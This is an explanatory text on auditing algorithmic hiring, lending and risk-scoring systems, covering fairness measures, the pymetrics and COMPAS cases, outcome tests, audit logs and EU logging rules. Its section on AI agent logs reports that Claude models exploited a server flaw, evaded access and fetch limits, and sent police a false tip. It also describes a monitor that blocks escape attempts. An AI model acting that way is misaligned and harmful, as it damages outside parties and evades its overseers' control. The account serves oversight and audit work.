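An auditor can calculate selection rates from the decisions alone, but calculating error rates also requires knowing what happened afterwards. If a system predicts reoffending, its false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it labelled high risk, and its false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it labelled low risk. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happened. If applicants with an estimated 70% chance of repaying repay 70% of the time in one group but 55% of the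 time in another, the score is not calibrated across the groups.

### When group membership is missing

Many organisations do not record race, or they let people decline to state it. The auditor can survey the applicants, match them to other records such as the employer's personnel files, or estimate their race from names and addresses. Errors in these estimates usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group really belong to the other, the auditor will measure 48% and 42%. The auditing firm BABL AI requires companies that infer race or sex to justify their method and carry its errors through to the impact ratios (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2023).

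Analyzing only the people who reported their race avoids these errors but can introduce others. Suppose a tool recommends half of 500 Black applicants and half of 500 white applicants. Among the white applicants, 60% report their race whatever the result. Among the Black applicants, 60% of those the tool rejects report their race, but only 40% of those it recommends do. The recorded selection rates will be 40% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.8, although the tool recommended half of each group.

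The auditor can check for this problem without knowing anyone's race by comparing people who reported their race with people who did not. In the example, the tool recommended 45% of those who reported it and 56% of those who did not, a warning sign that the missing data matter. Equal rates would be reassuring, but opposite patterns in the two racial groups could still cancel out. Either way, the report should state how many people the racial comparison leaves out.

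### Two audits that pymetrics passed

Three outside examinations of the hiring company pymetrics reached different conclusions. Current employees of the company's clients play a set of online games, and pymetrics trains a model for each role to distinguish their play from that of a general sample. Applicants then play the same games, and the model either recommends them or does not.

In 2020 pymetrics paid for an audit by a team that included Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, the two researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr*. It paid through a grant to their university, before the team delivered its findings. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team inspected the source code and seven completed model-building files. The code calculated impact ratios correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The team also tried and failed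 to get a biased model past the company's checks by supplying manipulated training data. They concluded that pymetrics had passed. Their full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), also confirmed that the process produced models that satisfied the four-fifths rule.

However, the audit covered only the tests that pymetrics ran before it released a model. The company ran these tests on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each racial group. Wilson and colleagues could not establish that this group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. They thought this mattered less because pymetrics said that it retested released models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover those later tests.

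BABL AI's 2023 audit for New York City's Local Law 144 did use real applicants. pymetrics ran the calculations itself, on applications from 2022, and BABL AI checked the company's work against a list of criteria. The figures pooled all the jobs. The models recommended 50.7% of Black applicants and 55.4% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.915, and pymetrics passed again. The calculation left out 200,486 people whose race and sex were unknown, roughly three in ten. The published tables also disagree on the number of men, with 237,416 in the table by race and sex and 197,821 in the table by sex alone, so someone may have swapped the labels in one of them.

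### The same company, one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues then obtained almost 4.2 million applications, which about 3.4 million people had submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could not veto the findings. Across the pooled applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which was similar to the earlier result. The researchers then tested each position separately.

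| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Group's applications that went to the corrected set | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
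| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. The 25.87% is a share of all applications that Black applicants sent to the 82 positions, including those the models recommended. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gave it as a share of Black applicants instead. The number of extra recommendations, about 7% of all applications from Black applicants, is a better guide to the size of the harm.

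Race was missing for 59.83% of applicants. pymetrics had told Wilson's team that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but employers decide whether the company may collect such data. Bommasani and colleagues did not estimate anyone's race, partly because they had no names. They expect their figures to understate the problem because they could not test positions where few people had reported their race. That is plausible for the number of affected positions, but uneven reporting could either exaggerate or hide a gap in any single position.

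Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that some positions in earlier research were overseas and may not have been subject to US law. The same may be true of her own team's data, in which only 16% of the applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. The team had no record of job performance, so they could compare selection rates but not error rates or calibration. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but stressed that the study has no causal evidence. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

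Wilson's team may still have read the code correctly, because a model can pass on a balanced reference group and fail on the people who actually apply. The difference from BABL AI's result comes mainly from pooling, as in the example of drivers and clerks.

Because the records covered the same applicants across employers, they also revealed a harm that no impact ratio would show. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. One likely reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other employers. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the earlier field experiment at 108 large US companies, which did not share a single screening system. The researchers' best-known figure,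 that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten, is less reliable because only 522 people applied to exactly ten.

### COMPAS and two meanings of equal treatment

COMPAS is a risk score that US courts have used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It runs from 1 to 10 and does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores with later arrests and called COMPAS biased against Black defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives the figures. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a high-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk score.

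Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Both sides were describing the same data, and their claims could both be true.

An example with 1,000 people in each group shows why. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk reoffend. The labels therefore mean the same thing in both groups.

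| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| High risk and reoffended | 300 | 150 |
| Labelled low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Low risk and reoffended | 100 | 150 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high risk as such a person in group B. The cause is the difference in base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and f the false negative rate. The system correctly labels (1 − f)p of the group as high risk. For each of these people, it wrongly labels (1 − v) ÷ v others. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives:

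false positive rate = (1 − f) × (1 − v) ÷ v × p ÷ (1 − p)

If v and f are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless everyone the label marks as high risk goes on to reoffend. In that case v is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A calibrated score cannot have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and also the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

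*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports a method that kept COMPAS scores calibrated while equalising the error rates of the high-risk and low-risk labels. The method requires only the scores to be calibrated, so the same label can correspond to different reoffending rates in each group. In the example, if group B had the same error rates as group A, 49% of its high-risk people would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A. A judge who saw only the label would then overestimate the risk from people in group B.

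An auditor should therefore report base rates, error rates and calibration together, and say which of them the standard requires. Calibration alone is a weak safeguard. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) warns that a provider can manipulate it, and that nobody can detect this from scores and outcomes alone. For example, a lender could ignore individual histories in one district and score every resident at the district's average chance of repaying. The score would be calibrated, but if that average fell below the lender's cutoff, the lender would refuse even the most reliable residents.

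The base rates may be misleading as well. ProPublica's data recorded arrests, and if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime. A score that predicts arrests accurately may then overstate the difference in offending.

### Becker's outcome test

Groups with different approval rates may also differ in ways that justify the gap. An auditor can adjust for income and credit history, but the lender may have used information that is not in the file. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how approved cases turned out instead. If a bank's loans to Black borrowers are repaid more often than its loans to white borrowers, the bank may be approving only exceptionally reliable Black applicants. Researchers have since applied this outcome test to lending, hiring, police searches and scientific publishing.

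The test is flawed because it compares averages, while discrimination concerns the threshold. Suppose the lender with the 60% threshold receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Every approved applicant has either a 95% or a 65% chance of repaying.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved with a 95% chance | 300 (50%) | 40 (10%) |
| Approved with a 65% chance | 300 (50%) | 360 (90%) |
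| Expected to repay | 480 (80%) | 272 (68%) |

The lender applies the same threshold to both groups, but group A has more applicants far above it, so its borrowers repay more often. Becker's test would wrongly indicate that the lender holds group A to a higher standard. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, because the average repayment rate includes people well above the margin at which the lender decides.

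The test can also miss real discrimination. If the lender required a 70% chance of repayment from a third group, and half of the group's approved applicants had a 75% chance and half had an 85% chance, they too would repay 80% of the time. The outcome test would show no difference from group A, even though the lender would approve applicants with a 65% chance if they were in group A but refuse them if they were in the third group.

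### Estimating the threshold itself

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel proposed the threshold test to address this problem. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make the outcome test misleading in practice. The threshold test uses a simple model of a search, which *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) also uses. An officer stops a driver, estimates the chance that the driver is carrying contraband, and searches if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold may depend on the driver's race, and a lower threshold for one group means that the officer searches its members on weaker evidence.

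The records contain the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that found something, but not the officer's estimates or the thresholds. The statistical model estimates which combinations of threshold and risk distribution (the spread of chances within a group) would produce both figures, which gives a range of plausible thresholds for each group.

Many combinations of threshold and risk distribution may fit the same records. For each group, the records supply two rates, but there are at least three unknowns, namely the threshold and the centre and spread of the risk distribution. The model has to make up the difference with assumptions about the distribution's shape. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the estimates are sensitive to these assumptions. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate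 Impact* (2018) says that the test takes considerable statistical expertise to run and understand.

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler rule, which indicates discrimination against a group only if the lender approves its members less often and those it approves repay more often. Suppose the lender's threshold for women is no higher than its threshold for men. If women are generally more likely to repay, the lender will approve them at least as often as men. If they are generally less likely to repay, the women it approves will repay no more often than the men it approves. Women can therefore have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate only if the lender holds them to a higher threshold. In the example of groups A and B, the group with the lower approval rate also has the lower repayment rate, so the rule correctly gives no evidence of discrimination.

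The argument assumes that one group is generally the better risk, so that as the estimated chance of repaying rises, the proportion of applicants who are women either rises throughout or falls throughout. This can fail if one group's chances of repaying are more spread out than the other's. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a lender applies a 50% threshold to everyone and approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. Under the rule, this would wrongly count as discrimination.

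They checked the assumption with data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police searches, and found that it held approximately in all four. They then applied the rule to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies. They found widespread evidence that police searched Black and Hispanic people at a higher rate and found contraband on them at a lower rate, which are the signs of discrimination in searches. They acknowledge that the check on lending is weaker because they knew who repaid only among people who had received a loan.

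### Outcomes that nobody observed

That weakness affects most outcome testing. A bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. This is called the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines whose outcome, or label, the auditor can see. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and credit. In some, the outcome exists but is unrecorded, as when a doctor doesn't order a test for a patient who has the disease. In others, such as lending, the refusal prevents the outcome from happening.

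The problem affects error rates, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that it does not affect comparisons of selection rates, because these do not use outcomes. Accuracy among the people a system accepted may also overstate how well the system performs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of defendants whom a court refused bail but who would not have reoffended. The records never show that detaining them was a mistake.

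The auditor can still calculate the range of results that the missing outcomes allow. In group A, the lender approved 600 people, of whom 480 repaid, and refused 400. The lender approved all the applicants who would repay if none of those 400 would have, but only 480 of 880, or 55%, if all of them would have. For group B, the range is 31% to 100%. The ranges overlap so much that the auditor cannot tell from the records which group's applicants who would repay were refused more often.

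Assumptions can narrow these ranges. If refused applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones, the lower limits rise to 60% for group A and 40% for group B. Lenders often go further and predict the missing outcomes from those of similar borrowers. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, which is known as reject inference. The prediction will be wrong if the lender refused people for reasons missing from the file, such as something an applicant said in an interview.

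Accepting some people whom the system would have refused provides better evidence. If the lender approved a random 100 of the 400 refused applicants in group A and 50 repaid, the auditor could estimate that about 200 of the 400 would have repaid. By that estimate, the lender originally approved about 71% of the reliable applicants in group A, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 75%. Bana recommends that employers do something similar by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they fare.

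A lender can estimate the cost of such an experiment, but a court can hardly release defendants at random. Courts sometimes assign cases to judges more or less at random, though, and some judges are stricter than others. The outcomes of defendants whom a lenient judge released but a strict judge would have detained show what happens close to the threshold. Gaebler and Goel consider this approach statistically compelling, but it requires records that identify the judge in each case.

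## Keeping and reading audit logs

Every outcome test depends on records made at the time. An audit log records inputs, outputs, system versions and human actions so that an auditor can reconstruct decisions. An auditor cannot tell how any one decision was made from a list of applicants and final decisions.

### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse supervisor job on 3 March. The résumé tool recommends rejecting her, the employer rejects her, and she complains in May. The table lists what the log should contain about her application.

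| Field | Entry | Question the auditor cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Her résumé file and the text the tool extracted from it | Did the model receive the whole résumé? |
| Output | "Do not interview", with a short summary | What did the recruiter see? |
| Score | 68 | How close was she to passing? |
| Model and prompt version | Model 4.1, prompt 12 | Which system should the auditor rerun? |
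| Threshold | 70 | Why did 68 lead to a rejection? |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 | Which settings and staff were in place? |
| Human action | A named recruiter opened the file at 14:15 and accepted the recommendation | Did a person review the decision or change it? |
| People filtered out | 60 of the 300 applicants, each with the rule that removed them | Who never received a score? |

In this case, the extracted text stops halfway down the résumé because the tool misread a two-column layout. The auditor runs the full text through the same model and prompt, and the score rises to 74, so the extraction tool caused the low score. An auditor who had only the original résumé and the score might have blamed the model.

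The log's other fields show that the employer lowered the threshold to 65 on 5 March, so her score of 68 would have passed two days later. The same recruiter also invited a man with a score of 66 to an interview while the threshold was still 70. If the log omitted human overrides, the auditor would wrongly attribute that invitation to the tool.

Counting the applicants who were filtered out before scoring can change the audit result for the whole job. Suppose 150 men and 150 women applied, and a rule requiring a forklift licence removed 15 men and 45 women. The tool then passed 54 of the remaining 135 men and 42 of the remaining 105 women, which is 40% of each group, so an auditor with records of only the scored applicants would find no disparity. Among everyone who applied, however, 36% of men and 28% of women passed, an impact ratio of 0.78.

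These fields cover a single decision. To trace a fault to its origin, the auditor also needs to know how the provider built the model. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends identifiers for the training data and for the run that produced the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are inadequate where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, evidence of oversight requires more than an organisation chart and includes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, and the event that should trigger an intervention.

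### The Barcelona Activa audit

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Each of the seven stages in the process left gaps in the records.

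| Stage | What happened | What the auditor could not find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submitted a vacancy | A documented procedure for checking its requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigned an analyst | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst chose search terms | The terms |
| 4 | The analyst searched TalentClue | The filters used, and the platform's matching rules |
| 5 | TalentClue returned some profiles | The profiles it excluded |
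| 6 | The analyst chose a shortlist | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviewed and decided | Systematic data on what happened after the shortlist |

Overall, men and women appeared to fare about equally. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions, so the records used for this comparison are incomplete.

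The agency did record the shortlists, and these showed larger gaps. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 1.010 for lower-paid jobs and 0.829 for higher-paid ones. For full-time jobs it was 0.758, while women did slightly better than men in part-time jobs. The shortlisting rate was 3.51% for non-binary candidates and 11.89% for men, but there were only 285 entries for non-binary candidates. No candidates aged 55 or over appeared, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency had failed to reach them, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them from the data.

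The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have halved too, to about 3.3 points. It shrank further, so women's relative position improved, but the records do not show why.

The ratio of 0.786 is a weaker finding than its p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. It is only just below 0.8, a US benchmark with no equivalent in Spanish or EU law. The significance test treats the entries as independent, although one candidate could appear in many of them. Men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the salary comparison must leave out many entries. The paper's figures for missing data are also inconsistent. It reports that 24% of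 records lack gender, which would leave about 378,000, but it also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, or over 480,000 in total.

Even a precise ratio would not identify the cause. TalentClue let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not disclose its matching rules, signal weights or any fairness tests to the agency or the auditors. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts could all have contributed, and that the available data cannot separate their effects. A record of search terms, filters and excluded profiles would at least have let an auditor check whether women were screened out before or after an analyst saw them.

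Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, carried out the audit using its own method, as part of an EU-funded research project. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, a service that a firm like Eticas could sell, so the recommendation deserves careful examination. The gaps in the records, however, are a factual matter that Barcelona Activa could confirm or dispute.

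### Protecting the log from changes

A provider that keeps its own log could alter it after a complaint, for example by changing the rejected woman's score from 68 to 58 so that her case looks less close. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any record into a short string of characters, and changing even one digit of the record produces a completely different string. In a chain, the software calculates each new hash from the previous hash and the new record together:

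hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Deleting or reordering records also breaks the chain.

However, the provider could rewrite record 500 and then recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the provider can send the latest hash to an outside party, such as the employer or a regulator, at the end of each day. The auditor recalculates the chain from the log and compares the result with the hash that the outside party received on 3 March. The hash reveals nothing useful about the applicants, so the provider can share it without handing over their résumés. A complete copy of the log held outside the provider offers more protection, because it survives if the provider loses or destroys the original, but it also puts personal data in a second place.

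A hash chain cannot show that a record was accurate when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every decision. The auditor can check for missing entries by comparing the log with an independent count. For example, if the employer's email system sent 300 confirmations for the job and the log contains only 280 applications, the 20 missing applications need an explanation. A provider may also give an auditor false answers, so the auditor should copy the log directly from the system where possible.

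### Replaying stored inputs

Stored inputs let an auditor test a new version of a system before it is deployed. The auditor first runs the old version on the stored inputs. If more than a few of its decisions differ from the recorded ones, the log is missing something that affected them, such as a setting or part of the prompt. The auditor then runs the new version on the same inputs and compares its decisions with the old version's.

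Suppose the log holds applications from 5,000 men and 5,000 women, of whom the old version passed 1,500 and 1,100. Rerunning it changes only a few decisions. The new version has the following effect:

| | Passed before | Newly rejected | Newly passed | Pass now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,500 | 100 | 120 | 1,520 |
| Women | 1,100 | 260 | 120 | 960 |

The overall pass rate barely changes, from 26% to 24.8%, but the impact ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.63. McNemar's statistic is 1.8 for the men and about 52 for the women, so chance is very unlikely to explain the change in the women's results. The auditor can then read the 260 newly rejected applications to see what they have in common.

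Replay requires the provider to keep old versions in working order, and providers often retire them. It also works best when one input leads to one decision. On a social media feed, what users do next depends on what the platform has just shown them, so auditors cannot tell from a stored history how users would have behaved under a new ranking algorithm. If the log omits people whom an earlier filter removed, the replay cannot show how the new version would have treated them.

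### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act classes AI systems used in hiring as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

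Article 12 sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the results. For hiring tools, the article does not mention scores, thresholds, search terms or excluded candidates. A provider could therefore argue that its log complies even if it has several of the Barcelona gaps.

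The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the same duty for providers. In both cases, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may change it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports a delay to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, confirms that date for hiring tools and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and sets 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. It does not change what the logging duties require.

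It also exempts many older systems. A résumé tool that is on the market before December 2027 falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Whether that deadline would cover a platform like TalentClue depends partly on whether its matching rules make it an AI system in the legal sense, which is hard to judge while the rules are undisclosed.

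### Privacy and retention

Keeping logs for six months is often too short for an audit. A lender may need two years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and an auditor with six months of Barcelona's records could not have seen the gender gap narrow. But keeping logs longer exposes more résumés, addresses and private messages to leaks and misuse. The retention period should depend on what the log will be used to check, taking into account, for example, how long applicants have to complain and how long outcomes take to appear.

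The organisation can keep different fields of the log for different periods. It might delete the résumés after two years but keep the scores, versions and decisions for five, with a random code in place of each name. It can store names and protected attributes separately, limit who may link them to the decisions, and record each time someone does.

Deleting a résumé would break a hash chain that included the document itself. To avoid this, the software can put only the résumé's hash in the chain and keep the document elsewhere. For short entries, such as a date of birth, it should add a long random value before hashing, because otherwise anyone with the hash could try every possible date until one matched. Deleting both the date and the random value then leaves the chain intact without revealing the date.

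To compare racial groups, an auditor also needs to know applicants' race, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act, permits providers and deployers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would work. They must restrict access to the data, not let other parties access it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could prevent an external auditor from receiving the data under this article. The provider would then have to run the comparison and let the auditor check the method.

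### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model takes actions toward a goal, such as searching a database or filling in a form. The model requests each action through a tool call, which other software carries out. The final answer may show little about how the agent reached it, so the log should include the instructions, every tool call and its result, any permission the agent needed, and the actions of any other agents it started. The software that carries out the calls should write the log and store it where the agent cannot edit it.

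If an agent took over the analyst's searches at Barcelona Activa, its tool calls would contain the search terms and filters, which nobody recorded when the analyst ran the searches. The excluded profiles would still be missing unless the platform logged them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on which pages it could fetch. Because of such links, a log needs to record the final address of each page as well as the address in the tool call. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

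In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a police department a false tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields blank. A record of the action could help explain it, but reviewing that record later could not stop the form from reaching the police.

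In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one. Anthropic had reported in July that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. If each incident took up a single transcript, a random 1% sample would have had only a 3% chance of including any of them.

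The search missed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it dated from January, and staff found the transcripts in August while preparing files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. If the logs had been kept for only six months, they might already have been deleted. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them. The review found no other incidents as severe, though it relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

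Anthropic has since introduced a monitor that checks an agent's actions during high-risk tests. If the agent tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations.

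An alert helps only if the person who receives it responds correctly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. An auditor should therefore ask for the alerts as well as the log, along with who read each one, when, and what they did about it. For a hiring tool, where harm builds up over many decisions, it may be enough to calculate selection rates for each job monthly, as long as someone has the authority to suspend the tool when a gap appears.

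## Why tests of inputs and outputs rarely identify causes

An employer that suspends a hiring tool because of a gap in selection rates will want to know what caused the gap. The audit log records whom the tool rejected, and a paired test shows whether a different name would have changed the score, but neither usually identifies the cause.

Suppose an auditor assigns men's and women's names at random to 1,000 résumés, and those with women's names score three points lower on average, a larger gap than chance would explain. Because the names were assigned at random, the two groups of résumés were equally strong apart from chance differences, so the auditor can conclude that the name affects the score, at least for names and résumés like those in the test. But the test does not show how the name affects the score. The model may associate women's names with weaker applicants, or the software that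 extracts the text may misread double-barrelled surnames, which are more common among women. Nor does the test show how the system came to work this way. An engineer may have written a rule, or the model may have learned the pattern from an employer's past decisions.

A test that finds no difference supports an even narrower conclusion. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot guarantee from a finite number of queries how a system will treat untested inputs without making further assumptions about the system.

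### Two models with identical outputs

A lender might use either of two hypothetical models, both of which start every applicant at 70 points. Model A deducts 10 points if the applicant is Black, and model B deducts 10 points if the applicant lives in the southern district. In the audit set, every Black applicant lives in the southern district and every white applicant lives in the northern district.

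| Applicant | In the audit set? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, northern district | Yes | 70 | 70 |
| Black, southern district | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Black, northern district | No | 60 | 70 |
| White, southern district | No | 70 | 60 |

Both models give any particular applicant in the audit set the same score. Adding a million more applicants of the same two kinds would not help distinguish the models, because each would fit both equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one explanation. Statisticians would say that the data do not identify the effect of race.

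An auditor who controls the inputs can submit a Black applicant with a northern address. A score of 60 suggests model A, and a score of 70 rules it out. A score of 65 would suggest a third model that deducts five points for race and five for the district. One query may not be enough, because a model that deducts 10 points only from Black applicants in the south would also return 70. To distinguish that model from model B, the auditor would need to submit a white applicant from the south.

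With recorded decisions, the auditor has to wait for such cases to occur. If half the applicants are Black and the district matches race for 975 of every 1,000 people, only 25 in every 1,000 help separate the two effects. To estimate the effect of race as precisely as if race and district were unrelated, the auditor would need about ten times as many records.

Sometimes no query available to the auditor can identify the cause. The lender may take the address from a credit file that the auditor cannot edit, or the software may reject an address that does not match the applicant's other records. Some pairs of models are also impossible to distinguish with any query. Suppose model C estimates each applicant's race from the district and deducts 10 points from anyone it classifies as Black. If it classifies everyone in the south as Black and nobody in the north, it gives the same score as model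 B for every input. An auditor would have to read the code or inspect the model's internals to tell them apart.

The same applies to intentions. A manager might have chosen model B to exclude Black applicants, or a learning algorithm might have produced it from records of unpaid loans. The scores would be identical, but a court might classify the first case as disparate treatment and the second as disparate impact.

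### Explanations fitted to outputs

Auditors sometimes use explanation methods, which summarise a complicated system by fitting a simple formula to its outputs. For the lender, the formula might be:

score = 70 − a × (1 if Black, otherwise 0) − b × (1 if southern, otherwise 0)

In the audit set, both brackets are 1 or both are 0, so any values of a and b that add up to 10 fit perfectly, such as 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or even 15 and −5, which would imply that living in the south helps. The software will still report one answer. A method that favours small coefficients will give 5 and 5, which describes neither model A nor model B. If nobody supplies the applicants' race, the method will assign all 10 points to the district, even if the lender uses model A.

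Other methods change the inputs one at a time and record how the output changes. Casper and colleagues report that many of these methods do not reliably identify which inputs caused a decision, and that a dishonest provider can exploit them to make harmful decisions look innocent. For example, the provider's software could recognise the unusual combinations of inputs that such a method generates and score them by a harmless rule.

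An accurate explanation can mislead by what it leaves out. If a résumé scores 68, either adding a year of experience or removing a career break might raise the score to 70. A provider that mentions only the experience tells the applicant something true but conceals that career breaks lower the score.

A language model can explain its decision, but Casper and colleagues note that these explanations tend not to reflect the model's actual reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found this with Claude 4 Sonnet.

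### Who or what skews a job advertisement

Research on job advertising shows how far auditors can narrow down a cause from outside. When someone opens a page on Facebook, the platform holds an auction among the advertisements that could appear there. The winner depends on how much each advertiser bids and on how likely the platform thinks this person is to respond. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list four possible reasons why more men than women might see a job ad:

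- The advertiser chose an audience with more men in it.
- The platform's algorithm favoured men, perhaps because it predicted that they were more likely to respond or better qualified.
- The advertiser asked for clicks or applications instead of views, and the platform expected more of these from men.
- More men were online at the time, or other advertisers bid more to reach women.

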